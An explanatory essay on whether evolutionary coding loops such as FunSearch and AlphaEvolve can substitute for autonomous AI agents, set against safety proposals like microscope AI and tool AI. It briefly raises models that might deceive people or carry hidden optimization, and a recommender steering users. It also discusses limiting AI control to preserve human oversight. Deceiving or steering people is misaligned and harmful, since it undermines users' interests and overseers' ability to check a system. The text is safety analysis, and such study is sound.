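# Can AI search tools compete with autonomous agents? Evolutionary coding loops and the case for studying AI instead of deploying it

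## Study-only strategies, search loops and agents

An evolutionary coding loop, or search loop for short, is a fixed procedure in which a language model improves computer programs by trial and selection. The model proposes a program, and an evaluator program runs it and returns a score without human judgment. The procedure then gives the better-scoring programs back to the model to use in its next attempts. Google DeepMind built the best-known examples, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. An autonomous agent, by contrast, is a language model that chooses its own sequence of actions, uses tools such as a command line or a web browser, and decides when to stop.

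Some AI safety proposals are study-only strategies, in which people learn from AI systems but take all actions in the world themselves. These strategies are attractive because a system that never acts has fewer ways to do damage. But people want advanced AI to get things done, and if agents can do far more of that than study-only systems, companies will probably deploy agents anyway. Search loops are relevant because they already produce useful algorithms, even though the model inside them only writes code, which is tested outside the model.

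### Microscope AI and the two kinds of competitiveness

The original study-only proposal predates all of these systems. It came from Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's Clarity team and worked on interpretability, the attempt to find out what a neural network computes internally. Olah thought the AI safety community had accepted too readily that somebody must build agents. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described Olah's alternative in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

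The alternative was to build microscopes, which meant training a predictive model on a large body of data, never running it as an agent, and using interpretability tools to see what it had learned. People could then draw on that knowledge when making decisions. Olah liked to explain the idea with Google Translate, which ordinarily takes in a sentence and returns a translation. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the network picked up while learning to translate.

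Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this into a two-step proposal called microscope AI. First, developers train the predictor and use interpretability tools to verify that it performs no optimization, roughly that it does not search internally for actions that would achieve some goal. Then they use the tools to understand what the model learned about the data, so that people can make better-informed decisions. The 2020 version mentions only human decisions, while the 2019 post also allowed for acting on the insights "in some automated way". Hubinger was not sure that checking for optimization makes sense even in theory, because a model that can answer a question like "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably has to run some sort of optimization.

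The same paper split the question of whether a safe approach can keep up with its rivals into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build the system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what people want advanced AI for, for example by filling the economic roles they would otherwise give to an artificial general intelligence.

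Hubinger was fairly optimistic that microscope AI could be competitive to train. The success of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, suggested that powerful predictors would be affordable, although nobody knew what it would cost to extract their knowledge. He called performance competitiveness "perhaps the biggest question mark", because the proposal gives up agents and relies only on improving human understanding.

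How bad that is depends on the use. Microscope AI would not provide fine motor control or help with the many small decisions that are too expensive to hire people to make. It looks much better for work that consists of a few important decisions, such as running a company or directing research. Keeping a person in the loop is cheap there, and some customers may pay extra to deal with a human. Microscope AI might also teach people enough to safely build other systems for the tasks it cannot do. Olah was the less hopeful of the two. By Hubinger's account, he mostly agreed with the essayist Gwern Branwen's argument that tools lose out to agents, and he expected microscopes to be uncompetitive by default.

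### How a search loop differs from microscope AI

People who use a search loop study the programs that the model writes, so the loop is not a microscope. Nobody examines the model's internals, which stay as opaque as before, or checks the model for optimization. In Olah's illustration, a search loop belongs with the ordinary Google Translate because its value lies in its output.

An evolutionary coding loop can still serve a study-only strategy because it outputs programs, and a program is a complete description of a method in a language that programmers can read. A translated sentence, by contrast, carries very little of the knowledge that produced it. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which introduced FunSearch, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) stressed that the system searches for programs that describe how to solve a problem,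 whereas most computer searches return only the solution. In one case the researchers read such a program, noticed a symmetry they had not known about, and used it to narrow the next search.

The other requirement of a study-only strategy is that people decide whether to act, which a search loop allows but does not enforce. In July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), which announced the release, quotes an engineering director at the software company JetBrains who says that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". It also describes the last step as deploying the optimized algorithm directly into production. A company that does this without reading the code gets a better algorithm without learning anything from it. Whether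 a search loop counts as study-only therefore depends partly on how people use it.

STEM AI, another proposal on Hubinger's list, is in some ways closer to search loops. It would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns to model people and is less able to trick them. Hubinger saw this narrowness as one of the proposal's biggest obstacles, but also argued that solving technical problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. That economic argument also applies to search loops, which work on technical problems too, but the safety argument does not, because their language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

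Training competitiveness is mostly not a problem for a search loop, because the loop normally calls a model already trained for other purposes and so adds little or no training cost. Nearly all the uncertainty is about performance competitiveness.

### The loop, step by step

To start a run, a person has to write an initial program and an evaluator. In AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and the rest stays in place as a skeleton. The initial program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. For a mathematical problem, the evaluator is often very simple. If the goal is to find the largest possible graph with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate (one proposed program) to produce a graph, checks the property, and returns the graph's size as the score.

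Next comes the choice of parents, the earlier candidates that the model will see. Whatever makes this choice is the search controller, and in a search loop it is a fixed rule. FunSearch first groups together programs that earn identical scores on every test input. It then picks group $i$, with overall score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. A group that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at $T = 1$, and about 7.4 times as likely at $T = 0.5$. FunSearch lowers the temperature as programs accumulate and periodically resets it, so the search alternates between choosing more evenly among groups and concentrating on the highest-scoring ones. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to be picked.

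The controller then assembles a prompt. FunSearch's prompt contains two parents, with the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, followed by the empty header of version 2, which the model fills in. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include instructions, past scores and relevant papers. Its model usually replies with an edit that gives a passage of existing code to find and the new code to put in its place. The model's part in the step ends with its reply, and it cannot run the program to see whether it works.

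The evaluator scores candidate programs. FunSearch discards those that crash, run too long or return invalid answers. AlphaEvolve can test candidates on increasingly difficult problems, so that weak ones drop out before they use much computing time.

The surviving candidates go into an archive, whose main purpose is to stop the search from settling too early on one idea. As *RankEvolve* (2026) points out, a search that always builds on the current best program soon stagnates. To prevent this, many systems combine an island model with MAP-Elites. The island model splits the candidates into populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into a grid by features such as code length and keeps only the top scorer in each cell, so a long program never competes with a short one.

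Then the controller picks new parents and the cycle repeats, typically for hundreds or thousands of rounds. At the end, a person collects the program with the highest score.

### A worked example: packing bins

Online bin packing is a small example of the whole process. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must be placed immediately and permanently in a bin, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. The candidate is a short function that gives a priority to every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest priority. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. Its initial program is Best Fit, a standard rule that puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

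Suppose that items of size 60, 50, 90 and 100 arrive in that order. Best Fit puts the 60 and the 50 in the first bin, which leaves 40 units free. The 90 does not fit there, so it goes in a second bin and leaves 60 units free. The 100 fits in neither, so it goes in a third.

Now suppose the model proposes a variant, which we can call the gap rule. It ranks bins that the item would fill exactly first, then bins that would still have at least 50 units free, and finally bins that would have between 1 and 49. Ties go to the fuller bin, and an unopened bin counts as having 150 units free.

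| Item | Best Fit | Space left in that bin | Gap rule | Space left in that bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Bin 1 | 90 | Bin 1 | 90 |
| 50 | Bin 1 | 40 | Bin 2 | 100 |
| 90 | Bin 2 | 60 | Bin 1 | 0 |
| 100 | Bin 3 | 50 | Bin 2 | 0 |

The rules first differ on the second item. Putting the 50 into bin 1 would leave a gap of 40, which only items of 20 to 40 units could use. If all whole-number sizes from 20 to 100 are equally likely, that is about one item in four. The gap rule opens a new bin instead, and the 90 and the 100 then fill both bins exactly.

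The evaluator only counts bins. In the scoring used by Peng and colleagues, the fitness is $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the fraction by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound that no packing can beat. The four items add up to 300 units, so the lower bound is two bins. Best Fit used three, which gives $e = 0.5$ and a fitness of about 0.67. The gap rule used two, which gives $e = 0$ and a fitness of 1. The gap rule enters the archive with the higher score, so the controller becomes more likely to show it to the model as a parent. A later proposal might keep the idea but change the threshold from 50 to a better number.

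One sequence is a poor test, though. If the items are 60, 50 and 40, Best Fit packs them into one full bin, while the gap rule uses two. Across both sequences, each rule uses four bins. An evaluator needs enough cases to distinguish a good rule from one that scored well by chance, so Peng and colleagues scored every candidate on 100 sequences of 120 items. They did not show those sequences to the model.

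The real searches found something similar to the gap rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that several of FunSearch's programs put an item into the fullest available bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin where more space will remain. On a standard set of test problems with the same range of item sizes, Best Fit used 5.81% more bins than the lower bound and FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more. The difference grew on larger problems. On the largest in that collection, Best Fit used 4.94% more and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more. A warehouse manager could learn from the code not to leave gaps that nothing will fill, and apply that lesson without running the program.

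### Agents, and the models they share with search loops

In December 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a developer guide that distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Search loops are workflows by this test. Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a coding agent, but it is also a workflow in this sense because fixed code picks the parents, builds the prompt and runs the evaluator.

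Course notes from the University of Virginia (2026) express the contrast in two formulas. Write $P_t$ for the collection of candidates after $t$ steps. A search loop produces its next candidate by

$$\mathrm{Vary}(P_t) = \mathrm{Generate}(\mathrm{Sample}(P_t))$$

where Sample is the fixed rule for choosing parents and Generate is a single reply from the model. An agent that takes over the step replaces the whole right-hand side:

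$$\mathrm{Vary}(P_t) = \mathrm{Agent}(P_t, K, f)$$

Here $K$ is a store of reference material and $f$ is the scoring function, which the agent may call as it works. Before it submits anything, the agent can compare earlier candidates, look things up, run its code, diagnose failures and try again. The model in a search loop can't do any of this within a step.

In the bin-packing task, Peng and colleagues' agents write their own test sequences, measure how a rule behaves on them, and adjust the rule before submitting it for official scoring. An agent could spot the problem with gaps of 40 units by looking at half-empty bins, while a search loop can only get past it when a proposal happens to avoid those gaps and scores well.

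Many systems from 2026 fall between the two designs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, which uses a fixed rule to choose the parent. A coding agent then reads the files, runs tests, fixes errors and consults the record of past attempts. In *AlgoEvo* (2026), the agent decides at every step whether to inspect code, change it, run a diagnosis or request a score, and it may stop before the budget runs out. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest. It removes the fixed rule and lets the agent query a database of everything tried so far, so the model itself controls the search. For a study-only strategy, Vesper already counts as an agent, because once the fixed rule has picked its starting point, the model chooses its own steps and has unrestricted access to the files in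 its workspace.

Developers train models for this kind of work by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), early versions rewarded a language model for single replies that people liked or that scored well on a benchmark, while newer versions put the model in an environment where it must take many steps with incomplete information. The model makes a tool call, the environment returns a result, and the model acts again. As *SENTINEL* (2026) explains, the reward may depend on the finished task or on individual steps. Researchers have used such training to teach models to run calculations with outside tools, browse the web, operate graphical interfaces and shop online.

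A search loop does not generally avoid all this, even though the model inside it never uses a tool. Search loops and agents now usually run on the same base model, meaning the underlying trained language model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran their agent and the systems they compared it with on Claude Opus 5. Ishibashi and colleagues adapted OpenEvolve, an open-source search loop modelled on AlphaEvolve, to call the same OpenAI coding models as Vesper, though OpenEvolve used them for one-shot replies and Vesper ran them as agents. Peng and colleagues likewise gave OpenEvolve and their own agents the same three Chinese models. Some search loops also train the model further, such as *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which keeps updating the model's weights while it searches.

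Search loops therefore differ from agents in who controls the search and what the system may do, not in whether they involve reinforcement learning. Microscope AI was supposed to be safe because its model was a predictor that people had checked for optimization. A search loop may well contain a model trained to pursue goals with tools, so its safety depends instead on giving the model no tools and no control over what happens next, and on the people who handle the output.

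Search loops do little to reduce the incentive to train agents. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better as its base model improves, and the strongest base models are now the ones that developers train to act as agents. A good enough search loop might, however, reduce the pressure to deploy those models as agents.

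## The case that search loops can deliver enough value

People mostly want advanced AI for what it would produce, such as new medicines, faster computers or better logistics. If search loops can produce enough of these, companies have less reason to deploy agents. Two of Hubinger's 2020 arguments about safer alternatives to agents support this view, although he wrote before any of these systems existed.

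One argument is that study-only tools can compete where the work depends mainly on a few important decisions. Adopting a new algorithm is usually such a decision. An engineer reviews the program once, and the company may then run it for years.

The other is his economic case for STEM AI. If people want advanced AI to cure major illnesses or develop nanotechnology, a system that does only technical work might be an acceptable substitute for an agent. Gains on that scale might also give the system's owner enough of a lead to invest heavily in aligning more general systems.

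### Programs that make the small decisions

Microscope AI would be little help with the many small decisions that Hubinger worried about. A search loop does better there because it produces a program, which can keep making small decisions after a person has approved it.

Google's data centres are the best example. Borg, the company's cluster manager, has to place each incoming job on a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. Bad placements waste resources, because a machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs even if half its processors are idle. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the function that ranks the available machines. Write $c$ for the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ for the share of its free memory. The new function gives the machine the score

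$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c=m$ and to more than 2 otherwise, so the function prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Suppose the job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine, and 90% and 10% on another. The first machine scores −3 and the second about −10.1, so the job goes to the first.

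The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the baseline was the function Google already used. The new function also beat the baseline on recent workloads that weren't used in the search, so Google rolled it out everywhere. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. This is Google's own account, though a mistake would also have hurt Google. Nobody could have paid people to make these placements one by one, and Google didn't need an agent to make them either, because they follow from one short formula that its engineers only had to approve.

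Hubinger also thought microscope AI would lack fine motor control, and that limitation is harder to overcome. Novikov and colleagues mention earlier work that evolved control programs for simulated robots, but tasks that require manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

Hubinger also pointed out that STEM AI could not help to align the next AI system, since it would know nothing about people. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without making alignment more likely. The base model in a search loop does know about people. In a company post in May 2026, Novikov and colleagues listed safety measures for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's uses, but gave no details.

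### New mathematical constructions

The mathematical results are the easiest to trust because outsiders can check them. The search usually produces a specific object, and a computation can confirm that the object has the required property, no matter how the search found it.

FunSearch's main result, from 2023, was about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each with $n$ coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. The aim is to make the set as large as possible, so the evaluator scored each candidate program by the size of the set it built. In eight dimensions, Romera-Paredes and colleagues obtained a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The previous record combined smaller cap sets in a complicated way, whereas FunSearch's program built its set from scratch. They also raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184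 per dimension, then raised it further by exploiting a symmetry they had noticed in the program. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the true rate is still very uncertain.

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported a much broader test, in which AlphaEvolve worked on more than 50 problems from analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the known constructions are probably optimal already, so a match is often the best possible outcome. The improvements vary a lot in size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. On a problem that Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets, it lowered the best upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

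The most famous result is in matrix multiplication, where the score was the number of multiplications of individual numbers an algorithm needs. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 for two 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. People already knew of methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Saving one multiplication matters because recursion compounds the saving. A large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of blocks, each block as another 4×4 grid, and so on. After ten rounds, enough for a matrix with about a million rows, the saving over Strassen's method is $1-(48/49)^{10}$, or about 19%.

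*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, including its failures, which partly addresses the concern that Google picked problems that suited its system. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. Two of the constructions led Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, to write separate papers. The researchers judge that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too much time, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. That limit may matter less in engineering, where customers often need only the right combination of standard ideas.

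New results on Ramsey numbers appeared in 2026. The Ramsey number $R(r,s)$ is the smallest $n$ such that every network of $n$ points contains either $r$ points that are all connected to each other or $s$ points with no connections among them. For example, $R(3,3)$ is 6, so any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. A network of $n$ points that avoids both patterns proves that $R(r,s)$ is at least $n+1$.

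*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve nine of these lower bounds, five by 1 and four by 3 to 6. The largest improvement raised the bound on $R(4,19)$ from 213 to 219. Each candidate was a search algorithm that had to produce a valid network. Its score was the network's size, doubled if the network matched the record and quadrupled if it beat the record, plus a small bonus for a larger network that was close to valid. Earlier records came from many specially written algorithms, each good for a handful of cases. Nagda and colleagues used a single set-up for all of theirs, although the algorithms it produced did not work on one another's cases. They have published the networks, so anyone can verify the bounds.

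### Engineering results at Google and its customers

The economic argument depends more on engineering than on mathematics. Besides the Borg function, the most valuable result from 2025 was probably a rule for dividing up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. The evaluator measured running time on Google's own chips. Novikov and colleagues kept half of the matrix shapes they had collected from users out of the search and used them to test the rule. The new rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Developing it took days instead of several months of engineering work, or instead of weeks, according to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues.

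The value of a result depends partly on what would have happened without it. In another result from the same year, AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip by removing unnecessary bits, but Google's ordinary design software independently detected the same redundancy at a later stage.

The company post of May 2026 adds results from a second year, including some from customers:

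| Use | What was measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors | Errors in detecting genetic variants | The model before the changes | 30% fewer |
| Power-grid planning | How often a neural network finds a feasible solution | The same network before the changes | Up from 14% to over 88% |
| Molecular simulation on a quantum computer | Error of the quantum circuits | Conventionally optimized circuits | 10 times lower |
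| Spanner, Google's database system | Data written to storage per unit of data requested | The existing storage rules | 20% less |
| FM Logistic, a logistics company | Routing efficiency | Its earlier, heavily optimized routes | 10.4% better |
| Klarna, a payments company | Training speed of a large model | The previous training set-up | Doubled |
| Schrödinger, a chemistry software company | Speed of models that simulate molecular forces | The previous versions | About 4 times faster |

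These figures are weaker evidence than the mathematics because they come from a company promoting a product, and the post does not give the test methods or the number of failed attempts. The DeepConsensus result has some outside support, since a senior director at PacBio, which makes sequencing machines, said the improvement makes its instruments meaningfully more accurate. The power-grid result is further from practical use than it may sound. Kohli and Vahdat write in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that AlphaEvolve showed the potential to stabilize grids in simulations.

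These results are mostly moderate improvements to systems already in use, and all of them could be scored automatically. None is on the scale of curing a major illness, the kind of gain Hubinger had in mind. An optimist can reply that moderate improvements add up when applied to something as large as Google's data centres, and that many more organizations have been able to look for them since AlphaEvolve's general release in July.

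The approach also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced an open-source search loop that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. To move to a new field, a search loop needs only a new evaluator and a new initial program. Most earlier successes of AI in science, such as the protein-design tool AlphaFold, used a learning algorithm built for one task, according to a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

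### Cheap improvements in systems research

The best evidence from outside Google is *Barbarians at the Gate*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025). It tested search loops, mainly OpenEvolve, on 11 research problems in computer system performance. The baselines were published algorithms where these existed, and otherwise rules that the researchers or a company had written. The loops beat the baseline on nine problems and matched it on one. On the last, compressing an AI model, the result was 14.2% worse at about the same size. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20.

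One of the problems was to finish a job on rented cloud computers before its deadline, as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies sell spare capacity as spot instances, which are 60% to 90% cheaper than regular ones but can disappear at any moment, and every restart takes time. Cheng and colleagues started from a simple greedy rule and scored candidate policies in the simulator from an award-winning 2024 paper, using that paper's policy as the baseline. After 400 rounds, they had a policy that saved 7% more than the baseline on average, and up to 16.7% more on some workloads, without missing a deadline.

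When the older policy falls behind schedule, it takes any spot instance it can get, including ones that soon vanish, so it wastes time on restarts. The new policy tracks how stable spot instances have been recently and waits if they look unreliable and the deadline is far enough away.

Another problem was to spread the parts of a large AI model evenly over many chips, and to do so quickly whenever demand changes. The open-source algorithm from which the search started took about 540 milliseconds. An unpublished one from a leading AI company took 19.6, and the evolved one took 3.7 with equally good balance. Because the company's algorithm was not public, the base models had probably never seen it. (This is a fivefold speedup over the company's version, although the paper's own summary table lists it as twofold.)

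Training data is a more serious concern for a third problem, ordering database transactions so that they conflict as little as possible. Under the original rules, the search only found the best published algorithm, which was probably in the base models' training data. Under looser rules, for which Cheng and colleagues knew of no published solution, it found an ordering method that cut total running time by 34%, though the summary table lists 20%.

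These results all come from successful searches, so they don't tell a user what to expect from a typical one. A follow-up from the same group, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested three search loops on ten tasks with two base models, running each combination three times for up to 100 rounds. On the spot-instance task, where a lower cost is better, the human policy scored 101.7. OpenEvolve averaged 112.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and 107.4 with Google's Gemini 3, both worse than the human policy. GEPA, another of the loops, did better than the human policy with both models, at 99.1 and 95.7. With GPT-5, none of the loops matched the human result on average at moving data cheaply between clouds or organizing a team of AI agents.

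The best run may still be the right one to judge by. A company can't count on any single run, but when each costs at most $30, as it did here, it can afford several and keep only the best.

### Failed runs, human work and the missing comparison with agents

Most of the published evidence consists of selected successes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated some of their experiments several times to get the best results they report, and Google's post of May 2026 lists no failures.

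AlphaEvolve did less well in one case where mathematicians used it for their own research. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices L(m,n)* (2026) used it to find lower bounds on the number of ways to split certain ordered sets into symmetric chains. For one of the two families of sets, the bounds were weaker than those already in the literature. The test was limited, because the mathematicians gave AlphaEvolve very little computing power and were not trying to set records. But they also found that its performance seemed sensitive to the scoring function, which every user has to write.

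People did a lot of the work in the successful cases, too. The outside mathematicians Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its 2025 discoveries, and advised Google on how to pose them. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. They also showed in an experiment how much a small hint can help.

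The experiment was about Nikodym sets in a finite plane with $q^2$ points. In such a set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points exists, but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result. For $q = 10{,}201$, the two formulas give about 94,000 and 1,030,000 points, ignoring constants, so the hint increased the number of points left out roughly tenfold. Researchers working on an open problem can't be sure that a hint like this is true.

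Estimates of how long it takes to set up a problem differ widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours. Cheng and colleagues spent a few hours to a few days, which they left out of their reported running times. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it to valid solutions. The shorter times may be partly because many of those problems already had a published result to beat, and some of the computer systems problems came with a ready-made simulator.

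A search loop can also save only so much time. Cheng and colleagues asked 31 doctoral students in computer systems how they spend their research time. Designing algorithms took 21.5% of it and evaluating them took 20.1%, and these are the only stages that a search loop automates. Even if it cut both to zero, a typical project would still take 58% as long as before. The students would still have to choose the problem, build the evaluator and write up the results.

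The biggest gap is that almost none of these studies gave the same task to an agent. They compare search loops with human work or with other search loops, so they can show that a loop is useful but not that it is a good replacement for an agent. Nagda and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could find structures like theirs by prompting a language model directly.

Within months, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, 2026) reported using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to raise the lower bound for $R(6,8)$ from 134 to 135 and the one for $R(8,10)$ from 343 to 345. The agent wrote and ran the search code, while Cremer set the goals and suggested strategies. It found the first improvement less than two hours after he first asked for one. In separate chat sessions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro model raised the bound for $R(8,10)$ to 344, given only a one-sentence request to improve it.

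The comparison with AlphaEvolve isn't fair, because Cremer worked on different Ramsey numbers, used newer models and started his searches from published networks, whereas Nagda and colleagues started from an empty one. Still, his result means that a record found by a search loop is no longer evidence that the problem needed one.

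## The case that agents will outcompete tools

The dispute over whether people could get what they want from AI without building agents is older than search loops. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the Singularity Institute, which was trying to make advanced AI safe. He complained that the group had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called tool AI.

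Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In the passage on tools, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he says tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then takes that action, while a tool explains it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in almost all existing software, and Karnofsky expected this to remain possible with a far more capable AI.

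A search loop fits this description fairly well, since it scores candidates and gives the best one to a person. Karnofsky's tool works from a fixed body of data, whereas a search loop gets new data whenever it runs a candidate. But he also allowed for a tool that could collect data through a few simple, safe actions chosen in advance and would propose any others to a person for review. He added that people could drop some of these reviews once a step had proved reliable.

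Tools also tend to become agents once they prove reliable. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator wrote that an automated program usually starts by answering a question. Once it does so reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible, because there is always more work to do. The commenter added that learning to do this without nasty surprises had taken long experience and many errors.

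### People as the bottleneck

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition will push nearly everyone from tools to agents. Karnofsky had discussed a race to build agents, but he pictured reckless programmers who wanted power, and thought the remedy was security measures to stop them. Gwern thinks demand from ordinary customers is enough to drive the shift. People who use Google Maps, for example, want to be at their destination, and directions are a substitute for that.

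A person who has to approve or carry out every suggestion also slows the system down. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $S$ is the overall speed-up, $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, so $p = 0.5$. Making the program ten times faster makes decisions 1.82 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster makes them 1.98 times faster. The overall speed-up stays below 2 however fast the program becomes, but a competitor who removes the overseer doesn't face this limit.

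People can worsen the results as well as delay them. In advanced chess, where each player works with a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later the computer suggested moves and the person picked among them. Gwern writes that by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

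YouTube, for example, switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the lead researcher, who called this the site's largest launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state". Steering users this way is an advantage for the company, but it may not be one for the users.

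Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to persist. (Olah answered that nothing compels people to build agents.) AI companies have behaved as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI among those promoting agents in 2025, and attributes this to user demand and investor enthusiasm.

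### What the bottleneck does to a search loop

Suppose a company needs ten working days to replace an algorithm by hand. A search loop might do the design work 20 times as fast and leave the rest to people. An agent might do the design work just as fast and also do the rest, at five times human speed.

| Stage | By hand (days) | With a search loop (days) | With an agent (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
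| Write the evaluator | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Design the algorithm | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Check the result | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Put it into use | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10 | 5.25 | 1.25 |

The search loop makes the project 1.9 times as fast, and the agent 8 times. If a new base model then doubles the speed of everything the AI does, the project still takes about 5.1 days with the search loop but only about 0.6 with the agent. This is why Gwern expects the gain from removing people to grow as AI improves.

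These numbers are invented, but the survey of doctoral students by Cheng and colleagues implies a similar limit. Even an instantaneous search loop would make the students' typical project only 1.7 times as fast.

The agent's column probably overstates the speed-up, though, because someone still has to decide what the company wants. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides the human work in an AI-assisted task into specifying it, breaking it into parts, checking the output and correcting errors. Automatic tests reduce the checking and correcting, but not the work of specifying the task. If a person in the example above has to spend one day deciding what the evaluator should measure, the agent's project takes 2.05 days and its speed-up drops from 8 to just under 5. In Liang's model, better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but doubling the size of a task still roughly doubles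 the total human effort unless the agent can handle the whole task alone. This proportionality follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, so the model illustrates the limit but doesn't measure it.

Faster thinking would not remove other delays. Liang points out that a perfect drug candidate designed in seconds would still need years of clinical trials. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing both a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the total time. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced each employee. The interviewers concluded that computing power for experiments would probably still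 hold back AI research.

Delays like these slow both agents and search loops, which narrows the gap between them. Suppose a trial takes 80% of a project's time. An agent that did all the remaining work instantly would make the project 1.25 times as fast, and a search loop that did half of it instantly would make it 1.11 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, agents therefore have the largest advantage in purely digital work such as software, where search loops have also had most of their success.

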